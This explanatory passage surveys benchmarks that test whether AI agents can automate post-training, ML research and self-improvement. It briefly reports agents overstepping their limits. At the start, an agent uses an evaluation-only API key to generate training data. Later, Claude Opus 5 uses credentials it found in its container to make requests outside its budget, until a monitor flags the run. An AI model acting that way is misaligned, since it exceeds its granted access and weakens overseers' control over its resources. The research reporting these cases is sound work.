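The same agent had an OpenAI key that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. It acknowledged this rule about two and a half hours into one run, but at around hour seven it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think that the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

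### Newer scores on PostTrainBench

The gap to the official release has narrowed with newer models. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a method for automated post-training, compares several agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| System | Function calling | Creative writing | Weighted average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official model | 84.0 | 49.2 | 44.8 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 93.5 | 13.6 | 36.5 | 79% |
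| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 47.0 | 37.2 | 30.8 | 65% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 0.0 | 28.5 | 30.3 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.0 | 8.0 | 27.5 | 57% |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | 0.0 | 7.8 | 19.9 | 38% |
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0% |

These averages cover a single base model, so they are not directly comparable with the 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 10 points of the official model on science, school mathematics and health advice, so its high average does not depend on function calling alone. It was still far behind the official model on creative writing, where Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, so an agent's average does not show which tasks it does well.

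The choice of harness also affects scores on PostTrainBench. In Rank and colleagues' original tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with the Codex harness but 7.7% with OpenCode, hardly more than the untrained models. Several groups have since improved results by changing the harness, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). One of these harnesses organises alternative ways of preparing the data as a tree, and another separates planning, training and evaluation. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page takes its scores from the public leaderboard and shows the harness for each.

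### Why competitions are weak evidence of research ability

MLE-bench includes even more human results. It contains 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle and scores agents against the people on each competition's leaderboard. Rank and colleagues cite a system that reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions. But the organisers of each competition choose the question, the data and the measure of success in advance. A high rank therefore shows that an agent can build an accurate model for a set problem, but is little evidence of whether it could find a problem worth studying.

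In MLGym, a collection of machine-learning tasks in containers, an agent can change hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size, according to Meng and colleagues. It may improve its score by trying many values, which can be useful but does not require a new idea about how models learn.

### The same questions as two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no fixed metric, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so an agent could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

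Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions for up to six days each. One was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Claude worked in OpenClaw, a harness that runs models from different developers, and had $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit, and full internet access.

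The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. People intervened only to repair the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask the agents to rewrite the papers more clearly. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve, so most of them had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

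The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tabular data scored 1. The reviewers thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents gave up these hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to detect unfamiliar data in a few attempts and concluded that the model's internal signals could not be used for this. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

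Feedback didn't get the agents out of these dead ends. A second copy of the model reviewed their work, identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a different approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

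A numeric score would not have shown most of this. Both agents would have done well if the benchmark had counted completed experiments or reproducible results. The reviewers could also judge whether an experiment answered the question and whether the answer was worth having, much as maintainers judge whether a passing patch belongs in their project.

Kirgis and colleagues, unlike RE-Bench and PostTrainBench, found no significant attempts to cheat. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence did not support them. With so few runs, though, the lack of cheating could be due to chance or to the model, so it is not good evidence that open-ended tasks prevent cheating.

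To check whether the harness had caused these problems, they repeated the question on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better in finding a realistic dataset, but its experiments were also too small and it made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

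### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail on other questions. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and one that succeeded on 78% would do so about 5% of the time. The repeated runs all used the same two questions, so they add less evidence than runs on new questions would.

The grading was not neutral either, because the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. The researchers published the reviews so that others could check their conclusions. The faults the reviewers describe are serious enough that a neutral reader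 would probably also have rejected the papers.

The study also has no human result under the same conditions. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, so we can't tell from the study what a researcher could have achieved in six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since they left resources unused and the reviewers objected mainly to their choices. Testing a few researchers under the same limits would make this easier to judge, though such tests usually take up experts' time.

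The study also does not establish how much such judgement matters for building better AI. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at the leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a clearly specified measure. If most of it is improving such measures, agents could speed up AI development considerably while still being unable to write an acceptable paper.

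## Can agents improve the training algorithm a repository ships?

In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, agents chose their own methods and human reviewers judged the value of the results. AI4AI-Bench, which Chi and colleagues released in August 2026, also lets the agent decide what to change, but scores the outcome with a fixed numerical metric. Each of its ten tasks is a research repository with a working training algorithm, and the agent has to rewrite the code so that it produces a better model.

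### Four hours of work and a clean rerun

The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU. It can edit any of the training code, run its own experiments and check a proxy metric, a quick measurement that takes little compute, any number of times. It submits only source code. Chi and colleagues apply its changes to a fresh copy of the repository and train from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent could not access then scores the last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the best score counts.

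The baseline is the repository's original code, run and scored the same way. Two of the tasks, weight averaging and pruning, normally involve no training, so their original code runs once.

The held-out evaluator prevents the agent from choosing its changes by the final score. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. In the study, agents edited training code in long loops, and each change was kept if it improved a metric the agent could see. After 300 iterations, the gains on that metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. The separate tests used different kinds of text and questions, so one would expect smaller gains there even without overfitting.

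In AI4AI-Bench, the proxy metric is more separate from the final test in some tasks than in others. In the task where a small model learns from a larger one, the proxy uses 500 mathematics problems and the final test uses 60 competition problems from another source. In the weight-averaging task, the agent can measure its work on 2,000 of the 10,000 images used in the final test. An agent that fits its method closely to those 2,000 images therefore has an advantage on a fifth of the final test.

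### Three fixed points on one scale

The ten tasks have metrics in different units, such as the share of puzzles solved or the perplexity of a language model. Chi and colleagues convert each result to a score between 0 and 1. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric can take scores 1:

score = 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ₀) / (φ_b − φ₀), if x is no better than the baseline

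score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ_b) / (φ* − φ_b), if x is better

Here x is the measured result, and φ₀, φ_b and φ* are the converted values for the uninformative model, the baseline and the optimum. For most metrics φ(x) is x, but for perplexity it is −log x, because the logarithm turns perplexity back into a loss.

In the pruning task, one agent's code reduced the perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. The optimum is a perplexity of 1, whose logarithm is zero:

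share of distance closed = (log 53.4 − log 16.2) / (log 53.4 − log 1) = (3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 = 30%

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37

Without the logarithm, the same result would have closed (53.4 − 16.2)/(53.4 − 1) = 71% of the distance and scored 0.74.

The choice of optimum matters as much as the logarithm. No language model can reach a perplexity of 1 on real text. If the best perplexity a pruned model could reach were 10, the same agent would have closed 1.19/(3.98 − 2.30) = 71% of the distance and would again score 0.74. A low score on this scale can therefore mean either that the agent did poorly or that little improvement was possible.

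The scale also leaves more room for gains than for losses. An agent that ruins a repository scores 0.1 lower than if it had left it alone, while one that reaches the optimum scores 0.9 higher. An agent with one perfect result and nine complete failures would average 0.1, the same as one that never changed anything.

### What the agents achieved

Chi and colleagues tested six models in 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Three GPT-5.6 models ran in Codex, and two Claude models and Kimi K3 ran in Claude Code. The table gives the best of the 29 results for each task:

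| Task | Measure | Original code | Best result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on programming examples | Attempts that pass all tests | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban puzzles | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Distillation from a larger model | Competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
| Training a model to rate answers | Correct preferences | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
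| Preference optimization | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning for images | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning of chosen information | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Generating molecules | Loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
| Weight averaging | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Pruning | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

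The mean score over all 290 attempts is 0.166. Sokoban and pruning account for 40% of the total points, and the other eight tasks average 0.124, only slightly above the 0.1 that unchanged code scores.

In 124 attempts, the agent's code performed worse than the original. Most of these losses were small. About 80 of the attempts scored at least 0.09, which means the new code kept at least nine tenths of the original's improvement over an uninformative model. Another 19 produced no usable model.

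Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250 across its effort levels. Because a single task can add 0.9 to a total, the next table also gives each model's average without Sokoban:

| Model | All ten tasks | Without Sokoban | Median cost of one set of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | 0.205 | $181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | 0.148 | $434 |
| Kimi K3 (highest effort only) | 0.174 | 0.180 | $30 |
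| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | 0.133 | $98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | 0.122 | $129 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | 0.126 | $48 |

Claude Opus 5 leads with or without Sokoban. When Sokoban is left out, Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol at less than a tenth of the cost. The costs cover the models' work during the four hours but not the GPUs.

### Did the agents change how the model learns?

An agent can raise a score without changing the algorithm, by training for longer or adjusting the learning rate. To separate such changes from new methods, Chi and colleagues had a language model read the submitted code and sort the changes into eight groups. Four concern how training is run: its length, its hyperparameters, the choice of checkpoint, and the number and placement of trainable weights. The other four concern how the model learns: the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule, and the training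 data.

Of the 263 submissions that the language model could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model being trained learns, usually along with something else, and averaged 0.226.

This difference of 0.1 doesn't measure how much an agent would gain by changing the algorithm. The stronger models changed it more often, and they might have scored higher whatever they changed. A new algorithm also helps more on some tasks than on others. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so that one task accounts for almost half of the gap. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to either change the algorithm or leave it alone.

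The classification is also rather broad. It counts new training data as a change in how the model learns, although Chi and colleagues elsewhere treat data and algorithms as separate levels of self-improvement work. This probably matters little, since only 21 submissions changed the data. Chi and colleagues also report no check of the labels against human judgement. That probably matters more, because a reweighted loss can be hard to distinguish from a hyperparameter change.

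Agents changed the learning method more often at higher reasoning effort, from 8% of submissions at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest. Average scores rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents also did more work. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the only ones with the lowest setting, the median number of evaluations in the four hours rose from 4 to 16 and the number of edited lines from 18 to 246.

Outside Sokoban, the three GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.097 at the lowest effort and 0.153 at the highest. Part of this increase came from more attempts producing a usable model. At the lowest effort, 5 of their 27 attempts on these tasks failed to produce one, and none failed this way at the highest. More effort did not always raise scores, since Claude Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort.

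### Perfect scores on Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a marked square. The repository uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same puzzle, to train a language model to play. The starting model solves 60 of the 512 test puzzles, and the original training raises this to 87.

Five attempts reached all 512. The successful agents dropped reinforcement learning. They generated puzzles, used a solver to compute the best move at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. The rules allow this, and it was a sensible choice, because trial and error is a slow way to learn moves that a program can calculate. But the method works only where such a solver exists. The new code is much better for training a Sokoban player, but it would not help a developer who uses GRPO on open-ended programming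 tasks.

The pruning results raise a similar question. The original code removes weights once and stops, while one of the best submissions then trains the smaller model to imitate the full one. This produces a better small model, but the comparison is between pruning plus training and pruning alone.

In the image task, agents train against the same frozen scoring model that is used to grade the result. A picture can score higher without looking better to people, so an aesthetic score of 17.7 may partly reflect images tailored to the scoring model.

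The Sokoban baseline also had less training than the submissions. Its original code finishes after 46 minutes, about 6% of the 12 hours available. Agents are instructed to write a recipe that uses the long run, so they could beat the baseline just by training for longer. Submissions that changed only the run averaged 0.126, so longer training alone did not usually bring large gains, but a baseline extended to 12 hours would still be a fairer comparison.

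### One run per result

Chi and colleagues report a single result for each of the 290 attempts, with no repeats, though they tell agents not to treat one training run as a full estimate of the noise. Claude Opus 5 solved every Sokoban puzzle at low, medium and high effort but fewer than a quarter of them at the two highest settings. Without Sokoban, its highest setting would be its best. One run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether extra reasoning led it to a worse method or it was unlucky twice.

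Taking the best of three checkpoints on the final metric biases the score slightly upward. If three checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation s, the highest score averages 0.85s above the true value. For a system that solves 17% of 512 puzzles, s is about 1.7 percentage points, so the bias could be up to 1.4 points. The original code gets the same benefit if it saves as many checkpoints. The bias is negligible beside a perfect score on Sokoban, but it matters more in the programming task, where all 28 usable results lie within about 3 points of the baseline.

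### One file and five-minute runs

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reduces the same idea to a single file. The file contains a language model of about 50 million weights, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent may change any of it. After each change, the program trains the model for five minutes and measures its loss on held-out text. The loss is in bits per byte, so models that split text into different tokens can be compared. The agent keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise undoes it.

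The short runs allow about a hundred experiments overnight. Other researchers now use the set-up as a test task. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, uses it and counts any run that crashes or exceeds its time or memory limits as a failed experiment.

If the agent is only tuning numbers, conventional search programs should do as well. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the file and gave each method 24 hours of training time, with three repetitions. One classical method, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that worked. Another, TPE, models where good and bad settings have tended to lie and proposes values typical of the good ones.

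| Method | Best loss, in bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 revising some proposals | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
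| Original file | about 0.991 |

Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the agent's edits behave like hyperparameter search and lose to both classical methods, which is too strong a claim for the best model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower average loss than CMA-ES and tied with TPE, with a gap of 0.0002 and a standard error of about 0.002. A tie in final loss also doesn't show whether the agent set new hyperparameter values or introduced new methods.

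The smaller Qwen model did worse than random sampling when it could only choose settings, and much better when it could edit the code. The best result came from having CMA-ES propose every setting and letting Claude Opus 4.6 revise 30% of them. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task, and they didn't count the language models' thinking time toward the 24 hours.

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) separated the effects of the two kinds of change. One group of agents could change anything in a smaller version of the file, and another could change only hyperparameters. On English text, hyperparameter changes alone reduced the loss from 1.153 to 1.147 bits per byte, while unrestricted changes reduced it to 1.123, so about four fifths of the improvement came from changes to the model's architecture. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules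 as short strings of characters, the agents restricted to hyperparameters did better than the unrestricted ones.

How much of an agent's work is tuning therefore depends on the data, even within one set-up. Changing the architecture also doesn't change the training algorithm in Chi and colleagues' sense, since a model with different layers can still learn by the same rule.

Five-minute training runs only weakly predict the results of longer ones. Wijaya trained 20 architectures on molecules for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.54. A method that learns quickly at first can fall behind later, but an agent that sees only the first five minutes will still keep it. AI4AI-Bench reduces this problem with a 12-hour rerun, although its agents still have to choose between ideas within four hours.

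### MLS-Bench: one component at a time

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to an open repository. In each of its 140 tasks, from 12 areas of machine learning, the agent has to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a loss, and can edit only the code that contains it. Settings that all methods share, such as the batch size, have to stay within fixed limits. In an optimizer task, the agent can still change the learning-rate schedule because it is part of the method.

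Making a model larger often raises its score without any new idea, so the benchmark also caps the number of weights. In tests without the cap, some oversized models beat the best human method.

The agent receives the code of at least three human-designed methods and has to beat them in at least three settings, for instance on different datasets. On each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. If the metric has an upper limit, the formula is:

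score = 100 × ((x − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

where γ makes the best human method score exactly 50. If the worst method reaches 60% accuracy and the best 70%, γ is 0.5, and an agent that reaches 75% scores 100 × √(15/40) = 61. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so a method that fails completely in one of them scores zero overall.

Agents could test their code three times before submitting:

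| Model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The human average is below 50 because different methods do best on different metrics and settings. Agents beat it in some areas, such as optimization and theory, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the best human methods scored 41.3. All five models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may have closed the remaining gap.

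Lyu and colleagues also told agents to improve performance by any engineering means, whereas the usual prompt asks for a new method. The three weaker models did better with this prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also reports that its agents combined and transferred known techniques. Many useful human methods also combine known parts, so this limits the novelty of the agents' work more than its usefulness.

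In another experiment, on five tasks about training language models, agents could divide a fixed computing budget among models of different sizes instead of running three full-size tests. Four of the five models running the agents did worse with this option. Choosing informative small experiments was evidently difficult in itself, and agents face the same problem in AI4AI-Bench's four hours.

MLS-Bench tasks specify which component the agent should improve, so researchers can trace a gain to that component with some confidence. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent has to find the weak part of the algorithm by itself, which is closer to a researcher's job. But a higher score may then come from longer training, extra supervision or a new loss, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

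### FML-bench and the variety of attempts

The eight tasks in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) are built on established research repositories, and each task addresses a general problem such as learning from few examples or protecting private training data. The original methods are well known, train in under two hours and leave room for improvement. As in AI4AI-Bench, the agent starts from working code and cannot change the evaluation.

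The main score is the best test result from any of the agent's iterations, which creates a larger version of the checkpoint bias. If 20 versions were equally good and had independent noise, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. An agent could therefore improve its score a little just by making many attempts.

Zou and colleagues also measure how varied those attempts are. A model converts each version of the code into a list of numbers, e, that represents its structure, and the diversity is the average distance from the mean, ē:

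D = (1/n) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖

Agents that explored more broadly tended to make larger improvements on several of the tasks. This is a correlation, and better agents may simply have more ideas. Different code can also implement similar ideas. In the long loops that He and colleagues studied, the edited lines stayed equally varied over 500 iterations, but the number of distinct purposes behind the edits fell by 50 to 70%.

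## How can improvement that builds on itself be measured?

Improvement builds on itself only if the product of one round of research is used to do some of the work in the next. When an agent rewrites a pruning method in AI4AI-Bench, the new method does not help it with the next round.

Meng and colleagues, who built RSIGym, follow a survey that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from recursive progress. A process is recursive self-improvement if the changes accepted in one cycle carry over into later ones. It is recursive progress only if the inherited changes also lead to better improvements later. An agent that gives itself a faster file search and keeps it for a hundred rounds meets the first condition. To find out whether it meets the second, researchers have to give the old and new versions of the agent the same system to improve and compare the results.

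### When repeated gains reach a limit

Suppose the first round raises a score by 10 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

The total never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds follow. In general, if the first gain is g and each gain is r times the previous one, the limit is g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. If r is 1, every round adds 10 points and there is no limit. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Small errors in r can change the limit a lot, and a ratio of 0.9 would give a limit of 100 points instead of 20.

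Gains can also shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit. If round n adds 10/n points, for example, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and the total takes 83 rounds to reach 50.

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, however much the system improves. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a short proof that when quality has a maximum, successive gains must shrink towards zero, because their total cannot exceed the initial distance to that maximum. For example, a system that starts at 40% can gain 10 points at most six times.

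Shrinking gains on such a scale are therefore weak evidence that a system is running out of ways to improve. A system that halves its failures in every round might go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, with the same gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points as above. A measure without a ceiling, such as the speed of a training program, avoids this problem.

### One agent improving another

*Auto-Enhance*, a 2024 workshop paper by Brown, Labib and colleagues, presented an early design. In this "meta-benchmark", a top-level agent tries to raise the scores of other agents, called reference agents, on tasks from existing benchmarks. The top-level agent can change a reference agent's harness or model, but the tasks stay fixed.

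Brown and colleagues tried four kinds of change. The top-level agents made reference agents more resistant to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text an agent reads), fixed bugs in harnesses, compared how well different models ran a harness, and made progress on removing knowledge from a model. Self-improvement would need these skills, but the top-level agent stays the same throughout, so its ability to improve agents does not grow.

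An informal open proposal, still a plan without results, would instead measure how fast a system improves over repeated rounds. The system would attempt a fixed set of machine-learning tasks, receive its score, change itself and try again. It may change its weights, its harness or the programs it uses for research. The resulting curve would show how fast the system closes its own gap on the tasks, and researchers could check whether the early rounds predict the later ones.

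This design comes closest to measuring a chain of improvements, but the speed of improvement would need careful interpretation, because a system that starts with an obvious bug in its harness would improve quickly at first. Each round would also need the same budget. If the tasks were the same in every round, a system could get better at those tasks without getting better in general.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

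Three newer benchmarks have "RSI", for recursive self-improvement, in their names: *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), *RSI-Bench* and RSIGym.

| Benchmark | What the agent may change | What stays fixed | Score | Agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIBench-Data | Training data and a few training settings | Starting model, training program, evaluation, budget | The chosen model's result on a benchmark | Four, on six benchmarks |
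| RSI-Bench v0.1 | A method, model weights or a harness, depending on the task | Scoring code and hidden data | One run on hidden data | None listed |
| RSIGym | Training data, the harness, or both together with training settings | Starting model, evaluation, budget | Share of the remaining gap closed | Six, on five benchmarks |

In RSIBench-Data, the agent prepares training examples for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open base model. A shared service trains the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The agent studies the result, revises the data and tries again. It has 16 hours and $500 for training, and at the end it submits one of the trained models. Each attempt starts from the same base model, so only the agent's records and data carry over.

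In 58% of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, agents later beat the score of their first valid attempt. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can learn from feedback, but chance could also produce this result. If three attempts were equally good and differed only by noise, one of the later two would score highest two thirds of the time.

They also report that 78% of the searches that continued after reaching their best score ended with a lower one, while the rest only matched it. No search could have ended above its own best score, so the figure mainly shows that agents kept working past their peak. This wasted part of the budget, but an agent could still submit the earlier model that scored best.

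### What RSIGym adds

RSIGym uses the same base model but also lets agents rewrite its harness. Its main score, the RSI-Index, averages the share of the remaining gap closed on n benchmarks:

RSI-Index = (1/n) Σ (final score − initial score) / (1 − initial score)

Claude Opus 5 closed 40% of the gap on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), 97% on AIME, 66% on GPQA and 20% on SkillsBench (office, science and finance tasks). About two thirds of the 48% average comes from AIME and GPQA, where the agents' harnesses combined several answers to each question. Part of the index may therefore reflect more computation per question.

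| Agent | RSI-Index | Gap closed on SWE-bench Verified | Spent on services, of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.481 | 40% | $1,910 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | 43% | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.434 | 43% | $1,096 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.409 | 22% | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.332 | 1% | $862 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.208 | 2% | $162 |

Each agent had one run per benchmark, so small differences in rank mean little. The agents could also evaluate their systems on the test tasks while they worked, which makes the scores weaker evidence of general improvement.

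In separate runs, Claude Opus 5 could change only one part of the system. When it changed only the training data, 6 more of 300 attempts succeeded on SWE-bench Verified and 5 fewer of 267 succeeded on Terminal-Bench. Changing only the harness raised the score by 17 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 12 on Terminal-Bench, but these runs started from a different model that had already been trained to follow instructions.

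In all these runs, the agent improves another, weaker model. Meng and colleagues also ran one experiment in which Qwen3.8-27B was both the researcher and the model to be improved. On the six SkillsBench tasks it used to compare versions, its score rose from 58% to 75%. On all 37 tasks, the chosen version scored 56.3% and the original scored 56.7%. The experiment had only one round, and Meng and colleagues have not tested whether any of the improved systems do better research in a later round.

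Fixed budgets are also hard to enforce. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its container and used them for 15 requests that did not count towards its budget. A monitoring agent reported this, and Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it.

### Do timetables and towers measure self-improvement?

Of these benchmarks, RSI-Bench separates practice from scoring most strictly. An agent starts from a weak baseline and can run many rounds of experiments on visible data. A sealed container without internet access then runs the finished product once on hidden data. The baseline scores 0, a reference solution 0.3, the best known solution 0.6 and an upper bound 1.

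The benchmark's stated aim is to test whether an agent can improve itself over a long period. It has 110 tasks, including three that are still planned. Only eight are in the category for language-model systems and training, and another five concern GPU kernels, together making up 12% of the total. A broader count would add some others, such as designing a faster image generator, but most tasks are about subjects such as power grids, rail timetables, protein structure and transmission tower design.

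Such tasks can show whether an agent runs useful experiments and finds methods that work on new data, both of which AI research also requires. But a better timetable does not help the agent with its next task. Even the tasks about harnesses end after one submission, and the agent never has to work inside the harness it built. RSI-Bench therefore measures automated research in many fields, and its total score could rise without progress on AI development. Separate scores for the 13 AI tasks and the other 97 would show whether the same agents do well on both.

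### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Coding agents have an unusual advantage in self-improvement because their harness is a code repository. An agent that is good at editing repositories can therefore edit its own harness. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for practical AI systems, so researchers test each change on a benchmark instead.

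*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified by editing its own code. Much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower running costs. The model often had trouble producing new and workable changes, and a poor early idea could hold back a whole run.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of earlier versions so that the search could return to them. It starts with one agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor. Each of the 80 rounds has four steps:

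1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a sample of benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. Later systems mainly change how the search chooses or writes new versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants do well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or learn from another agent's attempt at the same task. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, or SIFT (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), has a language model compare the code of different versions, so that only the promising ones need a full test.

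| System | Coding model | Benchmark | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SIFT | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 35.1% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

Polyglot has 225 programming tasks in six languages, most of which require writing a solution in a single file.

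Testing accounts for most of the cost. Fu and colleagues put the cost of earlier searches on SWE-bench at more than $22,000. They give the cost of their own 35.1% result as $87 in one place and $150 in another. The harness behind that result also raised the Polyglot scores of two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, without further changes. The harness that Liu and colleagues developed with Qwen scored 96.9% on Polyglot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though some of that score is probably due to the stronger model.

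*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on an issue and so avoids a long search beforehand.

### Gains that stay on the selection benchmark

A harness that does well on the tasks used to select it may not do well elsewhere. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin and Huxley systems on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks. They compared both systems with their own method, ELITE, which uses no benchmark results during the search. In each round, ELITE writes seven separate improvements to the same agent, inspects the code and combines those that work together. It checks only that the new agent runs properly.

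| Harness, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search cost | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 | 43 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 | 16 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 | 5 hours |

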